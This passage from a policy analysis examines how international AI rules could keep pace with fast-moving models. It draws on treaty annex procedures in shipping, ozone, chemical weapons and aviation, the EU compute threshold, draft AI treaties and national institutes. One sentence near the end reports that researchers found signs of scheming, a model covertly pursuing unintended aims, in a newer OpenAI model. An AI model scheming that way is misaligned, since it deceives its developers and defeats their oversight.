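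Publication also matters for the other two tests. Nobody can object to an approval, or check it later against how the system behaves, without knowing what the developer claimed and why the regulator believed it. Developers will say that publishing a full safety case would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and they will be right about some of the evidence. A summary of the main claims, the tests behind them and the reasons for approval would reveal much less. It would also show other countries whether the approving authority interpreted "no unreasonable risk" the same way they do.

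## Technical annexes that can be changed without reopening the treaty

Governments can leave a goal such as "no unreasonable risk" in force for decades, but numbers, lists and test methods go out of date much sooner. Many treaties therefore set out the parties' duties in the main text and put the details that experts expect to change in a technical annex. Changing the main text usually requires ratification, in which each state formally accepts the new text, often after a vote in its parliament, but the parties can amend the annex by a quicker procedure.

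For example, an AI treaty might require governments to license any training run larger than the limit in Annex 1. If that limit proved too high, the parties could change one line of the annex without changing the duty to license.

### Writing the amendment rule

The drafters have to decide who may propose a change to the annex, who approves it and by what majority. They might let any member state propose changes, or only a technical secretariat. They might leave approval to all the parties or to a small council.

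A treaty's drafters also have to decide how to count parties that don't reply. Suppose that, of 150 parties, 20 accept a change, 10 object and 120 never reply. The change fails if two-thirds of the parties must accept it, but passes if it takes effect unless one-third object, a rule known as tacit acceptance.

The remaining choices are when a change becomes binding and whether a state may opt out. Opt-outs make a low voting threshold easier to accept, because no state has to apply a rule it has rejected. A change that binds every state needs broader support or some other check.

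### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is the main treaty on ship safety. After its 1960 version entered into force in 1965, governments adopted amendments to it in six different years up to 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none took effect, because each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. As more states joined, two-thirds could be more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. Many of the governments that did not reply probably had no objection but had more urgent business.

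In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all the stalled amendments and introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annex. The steps, which appear in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, an entry in a legal database, are as follows:

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
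2. The committee, which all parties to SOLAS may join for this purpose, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting.
3. Governments have two years to object, or a different period of at least a year if the committee chooses one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected. A government can also exempt itself for up to a year.

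An amendment therefore takes at least 24 months to go from circulation to entry into force, including at least 18 months after adoption. The amendments adopted on 20 May 2004 took effect on 1 July 2006, at least 31 months after the IMO circulated them. The IMO's timetable for its binding code on autonomous ships leaves the minimum 18 months between adoption and entry into force.

The IMO often takes longer than its rules require to bring amendments into force, because it groups them so that shipyards and owners do not face constant changes. i-law lists four sets of SOLAS amendments, adopted between May 2016 and May 2018, that all took effect on 1 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the earliest was adopted.

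Tacit acceptance is still much faster than the alternative. The IMO's founding convention has no tacit acceptance rule. An amendment that changed the organisation's internal structure by adding one of its committees to the text was adopted in November 1991 and took effect 17 years later, in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

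The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2, the parties can "adjust" the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds all parties, even those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

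The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted its first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The adjustments adopted in November 2018 took effect just over seven months later, on 21 June 2019 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*).

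A larger change in 2007 concerned HCFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The U.S. Department of State's *Adjustments To The Montreal Protocol Would Speed Elimination Of Ozone-Depleting Substances* describes a U.S. proposal of 14 March to end their use ten years earlier. EIA, a campaign group, counted six proposals in all in its briefing *HCFC Phase Out* (2007), including ones from Mauritania, Micronesia, and Argentina and Brazil. The parties agreed on a faster timetable in September, and EFCTC, a trade body, expected it to be in force before June 2008, less than 15 months after the U.S. proposal.

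In practice the parties have agreed on adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a country that expects to be outvoted gains little by holding out.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty is much slower, since it requires an amendment that states must ratify. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs, which had replaced many of the older refrigerants. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. The procedure explains only part of the difference in speed. In 2007 the parties already agreed to eliminate HCFCs and were arguing about dates. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate, so the parties first had to decide whether an ozone treaty should deal with climate change.

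### The first change to the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex with lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Amending the main text requires a conference at which no state votes against the change, followed by ratification by every state that voted for it. Changing the schedules is easier. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and a change it recommends passes unless a state objects within another 90 days. If any state does object, the matter goes to the Conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the official notice.

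Nobody tried to use this procedure for two decades, until the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, received the first proposals in 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records the early steps. *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) and *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), both conference reports by the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental groups, cover the rest.

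| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change, and Russia disassociates itself from the consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | A Russian proposal to add five families fails in a Council vote |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
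| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus, after Russia has suggested changes to its own |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The first proposal took 600 days. Without objections, it would have taken 360 (two 90-day periods and a final 180 days), so the dispute added about eight months. In return, every government present supported the final decision, including the two that had objected. No state had to ratify it, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) points out.

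The outdated schedules had done less damage than one might expect, because the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people, whether or not it is listed. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors examine. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by combining a general duty to prevent dangerous training with a list of cases that governments must report.

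### The 2016 battery ban

ICAO keeps its detailed rules on dangerous cargo outside its Annexes. Annex 18 requires states to follow the Technical Instructions, a long manual on packing, labelling and permitted quantities. Because the manual is not an Annex, ICAO's Council can change it without a two-thirds vote or a period in which states can register disapproval. ICAO publishes a new edition every two years and can issue changes in between. A state that departs from the manual must notify ICAO.

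By 2015, fire tests in the United States had shown that the extinguishing gas in aircraft cargo holds could not stop a fire in a large shipment of lithium-ion batteries. Associations of aircraft manufacturers and pilots wanted these shipments off passenger flights. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel discussed a ban in October 2015 but did not recommend one. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission supported a ban in January 2016, and on 22 February the ICAO Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft from 1 April, 39 days later. The ban did not cover batteries packed with or inside equipment such as laptops.

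Airlines could comply without new equipment by refusing the shipments, and cargo aircraft could still carry the batteries. The Council described the ban as an interim measure until a new packaging standard was ready. It expected the standard by 2018, but the ban remained in force long after that.

The table compares the four cases and shows how much the time horizon of AI models would grow over the same period if it doubled every four months.

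| Change | Proposed | In effect | Total time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS amendments of 2004 | November 2003 at the latest | July 2006 | At least 31 months | At least 215 times |
| Chemical weapons schedules | October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 months | 30 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | March 2007 | Before June 2008 | Under 15 months | Up to 13 times |
| Battery ban | October 2015 | April 2016 | About 5 months | About 2.5 times |

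An AI treaty could use the IMO's method with much shorter waiting periods, because developers need no new equipment to work out how much computing power they plan to use for a training run. Small ministries and parliaments would still need some time.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU already has a rule of this kind. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The threshold is in an article rather than an annex, but the European Commission can change it by a delegated act, a measure that legislators allow it to adopt on technical matters.

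The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council with a qualified majority of governments, but neither can amend it. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

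The scrutiny period therefore takes three to six months, during which the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. Drafting and consultation take additional time. The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold yet.

The Commission has less need to update the threshold than it might seem, because the threshold is only a first filter. The Commission can classify a model below it as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none. An outdated threshold means more of these individual decisions, but the Commission can still act on a dangerous model that falls below it.

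### What proposed AI treaties would leave to annexes

No treaty limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have states ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate those between it and a lower "Danger Threshold". Like the EU's threshold, both would "initially" depend on training compute, and that wording would let the parties choose a better measure later. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a survey of such proposals.

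A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues put these numbers in the main text to make the draft concrete, but think a real treaty might well leave them out. The draft explicitly leaves to annexes a precise definition of AI chips, a full list of chipmaking equipment, and the initial arrangements for monitoring training runs.

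A technical body could change the thresholds, subject to veto by an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director could immediately change a training threshold, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

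This would be faster than any of the procedures described so far. But the restriction would end if the Council did nothing, whereas silence has the opposite effect at the IMO. Either the United States or China could therefore stop an emergency limit from lasting more than a month, even if the danger came from one of its own laboratories. The limit could instead stay in place until the Council voted to lift it, but neither country would be likely to give an international official that much power over its AI industry.

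In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an initial five-year agreement to limit AI, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for raising the limit once AI became safer. The parties would have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. States could sign the treaty before settling its most difficult technical question, but they would have to negotiate that question later with a deadline approaching.

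### Disagreement over the number

An annex can be updated quickly when the parties agree on what they want to achieve and how to measure it. The Montreal Protocol's parties base adjustments on scientific assessments, and each controlled chemical has an estimated capacity to destroy ozone. AI has no comparable measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training.

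Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. The lowest would cover GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The highest would miss DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Much of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept and how much useful AI to give up, so better measurement would not settle it. Putting the threshold in an annex moves that political dispute to a meeting of technical experts, who have no special authority to resolve it.

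Even governments that want an up-to-date threshold may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years, the interval between the review conferences that Scher and colleagues propose. A training run just within their limit of 10^24 could then match one that needed about 2 × 10^25 three years earlier. Their draft would restrict research on algorithms to slow this progress.

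Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies will exceed a fixed one with models no longer near the frontier. Regulators would then spend time on ordinary products. The AI Act lists both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for changing the threshold, and leaves the Commission to decide which matters more.

Experts also disagree about which compute to count. Scholefield and colleagues note that some would count only a model's initial training, while others would include the compute used to improve it afterwards or to run it. If developers made most of their progress by letting models work longer on each problem, lowering a threshold for training compute would do little. The parties would need a new measure, and might have the same kind of argument over it as the ozone treaty's parties had over HFCs. Drafters could state the threshold's purpose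 in the main text and leave the choice of measure to the annex, but this would give much more power to whoever controlled the annex.

Frequent revisions would make these disputes more frequent. Heim and Koessler, whose work on compute thresholds Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Of the four international cases above, only the battery ban went from decision to binding rule that quickly, and it concerned a hazard that engineers could demonstrate in a fire test.

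### Binding states without fresh consent

If others can change an annex after a parliament ratifies the treaty, the state may acquire duties that its parliament would have refused. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. It warned that treating them as enforceable law would raise constitutional problems about giving law-making power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments to the treaty's timetables, but an AI annex that others could change would invite similar challenges.

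Defenders of such annexes can reply that a state consents to the amendment rule when it joins the treaty. This argument is convincing for a narrow annex, such as a list of chip types, but less convincing for a power to redefine which research is dangerous, because a parliament could hardly foresee what it was accepting.

Opt-outs let a state refuse a particular amendment. SOLAS allows this, but other parties then do not have to recognise the certificates of the objecting state's ships on the points the amendment covers. Opt-outs would suit an annex on how to report test results, where one missing country does little harm. They would work badly for a limit on dangerous training, because the state most likely to opt out is one whose companies want to exceed the limit. An AI treaty could include a penalty similar to the one in SOLAS by letting other parties refuse services based on models trained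 under an opt-out.

Objection thresholds protect groups of states, and how the treaty weighs objections determines which groups can block a change. SOLAS counts both governments and the size of their fleets. The obvious equivalent of fleet size for AI would be computing power, but Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset. Under a rule like SOLAS's, the United States could block any change alone.

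The Montreal Protocol began with a similar weighting, under which the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to an amendment, reproduced by UNEP, that replaced this with separate majorities of developing and other countries. An AI treaty could likewise require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. But the first group would be so small that a few governments could block a change most of the world wanted.

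Sunset dates make a quick decision easier to accept, because the change ends unless someone renews it. The date should be in the rule itself, because a measure that is merely called interim can last indefinitely, as the battery ban shows. But Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does, and that lobbyists can organise around the renewal date.

Review by the full membership gives a say to states outside the body that made the decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection triggers such a review, and the change cannot take effect until the review is over. For AI, the parties could let an urgent change apply provisionally until they had all reviewed it. If the change turned out to be a mistaken restriction, a developer might lose some months of training, but wrongly delaying it might let a dangerous model go ahead.

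The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the wider membership much less influence. All parties could attend the conferences every three years and recommend amendments, but the Executive Council could adopt or reject even changes to the main text without their agreement. The technical body would test models to check whether the thresholds needed revising, but it would not have to give other parties even a summary of the results. A government outside the Council could therefore have to enforce a new limit on its companies without seeing the evidence for it.

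## Leaving the detail to national regulators and specialist institutes

Even with a quick amendment procedure, governments have to agree on every change to an annex. Under the last remedy, they would have less to agree on, because international bodies would set only the rules that change slowly. National regulators, AI institutes and industry groups would write the tests and limits that depend on the newest models.

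### Trailing-edge and leading-edge work

Roberts and Ziosi want ISO, the IEC and the ITU to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, well-established problems for which good practice is broadly known. They would leave "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test for an ability that models have just acquired, to industry consortia and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

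Technical standards give guidance on rules and processes, while technical specifications set more detailed requirements. A standard is enough for shipping containers, because manufacturers can build to the dimensions and strength it sets, and inspectors can test against them. A standard for language models might require developers to test for harmful answers before release, but someone would still have to supply the test questions and a method for scoring the answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, already publishes safety benchmarks that could provide both.

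Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the older bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write the main standards and lost out to newer organisations such as the IETF. But companies wanted internet standards so they could connect computers, whereas safety standards need outside pressure. The older bodies can add to that pressure because governments already rely on their standards and auditors already certify firms against them.

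They also rejected deep reform of ISO. ISO could make more use of its fast track, but the reduced scrutiny would help companies capture the process, and an AI institute would still be much faster. A complete redesign would be extremely hard and could undermine the broad consensus that gives ISO standards their value. ISO has in any case been moving towards trailing-edge work since the 1990s.

The plan depends on close ties between the institutions. MLCommons and the non-profit Partnership on AI have formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, but the AI institutes' ties to these committees appeared weak. Without such ties, a standard could require a test that nobody maintains.

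It can also be hard to tell which issues are settled. Bias looked settled when AI systems mainly sorted job applicants, but it became an open issue again with language models. Committees would need a way to hand such issues back to the institutes.

### How national action fits international rules

A state can write its own rules without breaking its international commitments. In aviation, it can depart from an ICAO standard by notifying ICAO of the difference. The ICAO Council adopted an amendment on aerodromes on 7 March 2022, and states had until 3 October, a month before it applied, to report whether they would comply (ICAO, 2025). By 2024, 188 states had used ICAO's electronic system to report differences.

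A state may also have to file because ICAO has become stricter. In one case recorded in EU Monitor, a database of EU documents, ICAO began requiring special approval in private flying for electronic flight bags, the devices that replace paper charts and manuals. EU law had no such requirement, so member states had to notify ICAO.

The system works only if states know where their rules differ. According to an ICAO text reproduced by the documents service GlobalSpec, audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective way to identify and report differences. ICAO still lists shortages of money and trained staff among the obstacles.

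A state can file a difference with ICAO only where an ICAO standard exists. As long as ICAO has no standard on AI, a state that writes its own rules for AI in cockpits has no difference to file, and other states may not learn of those rules until an aircraft operating under them arrives. Slow standard setting therefore leaves other states without this information as well as without a common rule.

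Under recognition of equivalence, one country accepts another's approval even though their rules differ in detail. ICCAIA, ACI, IFATCA and CANSO asked ICAO's Assembly to promote this, so that authorities would not have to repeat each other's certification of an aircraft type or audit of a maintenance company. For individual aircraft and crew, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention already requires states to recognise each other's certificates if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Recognition under Article 33 therefore depends on an international standard, however old. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade only asks members to consider accepting foreign regulations that achieve the same aims.

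An international rule can also refer to a specification written elsewhere. EUROCAE's *Industry Standards in Support of ICAO Provisions* (2024) counts more than 100 references to industry standards in ICAO's texts, mostly in notes. EUROCAE's earlier *Industry Standards in Support of ICAO Provisions to Enable Global Interoperability* (2022) proposes that ICAO check whether such a standard is fit for purpose without reopening the debate on its contents. GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, says standards take 18 months on average and changes to regulations take five years. Both organisations stand to benefit from wider use of industry standards, and EUROCAE's own AI standard has been in progress for about seven years.

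An international standard that leaves detail to an outside group's document can cite either a particular edition or whichever edition is current. A fixed edition goes out of date as the technology changes, but citing the current edition lets the outside group change what states or companies must do without another vote. For AI tests that may become too easy within months, a compromise would be to let each new edition apply automatically unless the international body objects within, say, 60 days.

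### What happened with drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for small commercial drones in February 2015 and received more than 4,600 comments. The final rule, FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), took effect on 29 August 2016, 18 months after the proposal. The agency had been working towards such a rule since 2008, so even national rulemaking took about eight years.

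The EU adopted common drone rules in 2019, which applied from the end of 2020. Until then, EU law covered only drones heavier than 150 kg, and each member state had its own rules for lighter ones.

ICAO's operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft were originally due to apply in November 2026, ten years after the US rule, and ICAO has since postponed them. But the standards and the US rule cover different flights. The US rule is for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) that stay within sight and, in most cases, below 400 feet. ICAO's standards are for international flights, mainly under instrument flight rules, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *ICAO Solidly Behind Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)*, so a farmer who inspects crops with a small drone never needed them. The EU rules are broader than the US rule, but they also put the riskiest flights in a separate "certified" category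 that works much like ordinary aviation.

The lack of international standards still made things harder for foreign drone pilots. The FAA required them to get a US certificate until such standards existed, whatever qualifications they held at home. But waiting for international agreement on small drones would probably have done far more harm. JD Supra reports an industry estimate that the US rule could add more than $82 billion to the economy over ten years. The industry had an incentive to estimate high, but even a much smaller gain would have been a good reason not to wait.

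Going first also let the FAA learn from experience. It began by exempting individual operators from its ordinary rules, and its 2016 rule largely kept the conditions it had set for them. The rule allowed waivers from many of its limits if an operator could show that a flight would be safe. Night flights needed a waiver until 2021, when the FAA allowed them without one if the pilot had up-to-date training and the drone had anti-collision lights.

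States had asked ICAO for a framework for drones outside international instrument flight, and ICAO then looked for common features in the rules that many states already had. The resulting model regulations, ICAO (2020), draw on those of Vanuatu, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States. They suggest limits of 25 kg and 120 metres, close to the American ones, and put the numbers in brackets so that each state can change them. States could adopt all or part of the text, according to ICAO's *New Model UAS Regulations to help countries* (2020).

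National experience thus reached other countries within about four years of the US rule. But the model regulations are only a template, and states do not have to report departures from them. Flying small drones within sight also did not solve the problems that held up ICAO's own standards, such as delays in the control link and interception by military jets. Experience with easy cases may be equally limited as a guide for AI. A regulator that has supervised customer-service chatbots for five years may know little about agents that can break into computer networks.

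### Who writes detailed AI rules now

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Most of the largest Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

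California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to explain how it incorporates national and international standards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

China's cybersecurity standards committee proposed security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023 and issued them as a technical document less than five months later. The document set a minimum of 2,000 questions for companies' test banks and recommended monthly updates, so the tests could change more often than the document itself. The requirements became a national standard in April 2025. China has also kept issuing regulations on particular uses of AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international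 organisation based in Beijing, lists measures on human-like AI services in April 2026 and on agents in May.

In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidance. It published a profile on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, nine months after President Biden ordered it to. In February 2026 NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents.

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in November 2024. The network has jointly tested AI models, and in February 2026 it published areas of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI developers founded in July 2023, publishes technical reports on how companies can assess and reduce risks.

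| Text or project | Work began | Text completed | Time taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Under 9 months | Law, applicable from January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Signed, applicable from January 2027 |
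| China's generative AI security requirements | October 2023 | February 2024 as a technical document, April 2025 as a national standard | Under 5 months, then 14 more | National standard since November 2025 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST's agent standards initiative | February 2026 | | | Under way |
| Institutes' agreement on automated evaluations | November 2024, when the network began | February 2026 | 15 months | Shared practices, not binding |
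| Frontier Model Forum's technical reports | July 2023, when the forum began | From 2025 | About 2 years to the first reports | Voluntary guidance |

Four of these texts took about nine months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in that period, compared with 64-fold during a two-year ISO project.

These times look short partly because the texts built on earlier work. California's legislature first debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill, the state took nearly 20 months. The EU's code rests on a law that the Commission proposed in April 2021, and NIST's profile supplements a general risk framework that took about 18 months. In both the EU and NIST cases, a slower text set the general duties and a faster one added detail, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

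The faster texts also leave many of the hardest choices to developers. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk but does not set them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that the second draft of the EU's code asked companies to define their own levels of risk, on a comparable scale "where possible". Much of the leading-edge detail therefore remains in company policies, which each company can change on its own.

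Those policies can go out of date too. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's latest public model was GPT-4 when the company published its safety framework in December 2023. The framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, but within about a year researchers had found signs of it in a newer OpenAI model.

### Few states can test a frontier model

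The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red teaming (deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail) and related evaluations, and only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

The worldwide shares are probably lower, because 13 of the 24 countries were high-income and only three were lower-middle- or low-income. The assessment also relied on public documents, which can show that a country has a testing programme but not whether the programme would detect a dangerous model.

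A country with qualified staff still needs access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report in December 2025 that drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, but much of its access to models before their release depends on developers' cooperation. The EU can demand access under the AI Act, and developers are unlikely to leave the EU market to avoid granting it. A small country without a frontier developer has much less leverage, and may have to judge a model from what its developer publishes.

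Most governments also have no say in what the institutes decide. At its launch, the international network's members represented 35 of the UN's 193 countries, counting all EU member states. Developers often release the same model worldwide, so if one changes a model to satisfy the European Commission, users in Peru may get the changed version even though their government had no part in the decision.

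*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write AI safety standards. It rates a group of like-minded states, those that signed a declaration on AI in Seoul in 2024, high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group open to all countries gets the opposite ratings. A group built around the United States and China gets medium ratings for responsiveness and legitimacy and a high rating for expertise. These ratings are the paper's judgements, but they fit the record so far.

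Under the paper's proposal, each group would do different work. The like-minded states could set safety thresholds, the United States and China could agree on how to respond to incidents, and the open group could work on shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model. This would save time on thresholds, but thresholds are also the rules that excluded countries might most want to influence.

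National institutes are also easier to redirect than a consensus body. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The international network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A new government can correct a mistake quickly, but companies and other countries cannot count on the rules lasting.

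### Diverging rules and forum shopping

When countries write their own rules, the same system may count as low risk in one and high risk in another. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies then have to repeat assessments, which burdens small firms most. Faveri and colleagues add that firms are often unsure which rules and standards to follow.

Some differences between rules are easy to accommodate. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, so a company subject to both can use the shorter deadline. Rules based on conflicting values are harder to reconcile. China requires tests to check that a model does not produce politically prohibited content, and many answers that pass those tests would be considered censorship elsewhere.

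Companies and governments can also exploit differences between rule-makers by choosing the one most likely to favour them, a practice known as forum shopping. A developer might take a proposal to whichever consortium will accept it with the fewest changes, then present the result as industry practice. Governments also have several forums to choose from. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims include safe AI development.

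Large markets limit forum shopping by companies. A developer can choose where to train a model, but it has to follow EU law to sell the model in the EU. Such rules do less to control models that developers use only internally. California's law partly fills that gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could move this work out of California, but its researchers might not want to relocate.

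### Sharing tests and recognising results

Countries do not all need to test every model. If the British institute has measured how well a model can hack into a network, a second country learns little by repeating the test. It would do better to test the model in another language or look for a different danger. Joint exercises can help institutes divide the work, and can give countries with small teams experience they lack the resources to gain alone.

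Countries can recognise each other's test results more easily than each other's verdicts. Suppose a British test finds that an agent completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A regulator in Singapore could accept that figure and still apply a stricter limit than Britain does. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label for each AI system that would list its bias, energy use and data sources in a standard form. Each country could then apply its own thresholds to the same information.

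Dangerous capabilities are harder to label, because test results depend on how testers run the model. An agent with better tools or more attempts may complete far more tasks. Countries can trust each other's results only if they agree on these conditions, so the network's work on automated evaluations is useful even though it has no legal force. But agreeing on methods still falls short of formally recognising each other's results. According to the World Internet Conference, fewer than 30% of countries had stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates and enforcing rules across borders.

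Relying on another country's approval also spreads its mistakes. Authorities around the world accepted the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Many countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews before letting it fly again. They could do so because they still employed engineers who could check the FAA's work. A country that gives up all its own testing to save money could not do this. For AI, a few regional institutes that check each other's results would give small states more protection than a single trusted tester, and would cost much less than 193 national institutes.

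### Whether international bodies adopt what has worked

Excluded countries would have a better reason to accept this division of labour if international bodies later reviewed the institutes' rules and adopted the ones that worked. Every member could then vote on the rules, with evidence of how they had worked in practice. Pistillo proposes a version of this for "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers would first agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, and a body such as ISO would then turn it into a standard that companies could cite in their policies.

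AI security is one example. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, intending it to become the basis of an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world, published a technical specification based on the code that April. After a further vote by national standards organisations, it announced a full European standard in January 2026, about a year after the British code. Countries that had no part in writing the code got a vote on the standard.

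This case is a weaker example of learning from experience. ETSI published its specification about three months after the British code, too soon for anyone to know whether the code had prevented attacks. The specification also covers fairly settled security practices, such as tracking a system's components and planning for incidents, and does not set limits on what a frontier model may be able to do.

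China left more time between a quick document and a formal standard. Companies had used its security requirements for more than a year before China made them a national standard. But they were adopted within only one country, and their political content makes them unlikely to become an international standard as they stand.

For frontier models, adoption has barely started. Fifteen months after the experts finished the EU's code, the Commission had still not requested a European standard based on it. Links between institutions can also weaken, even in aviation, which has relied on them for decades. EUROCAE (2025) reported that industry standards bodies were trying to reactivate the roundtable where they coordinate with ICAO.

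International bodies also need to know which rules have worked. Aviation authorities can compare accident reports, but only about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Without such reports, a committee may adopt the specification with the most influential backers, or the one that most companies already use. National regulators could start to fix this now by requiring developers to report incidents in a common format and sharing the reports with countries without their own institute.
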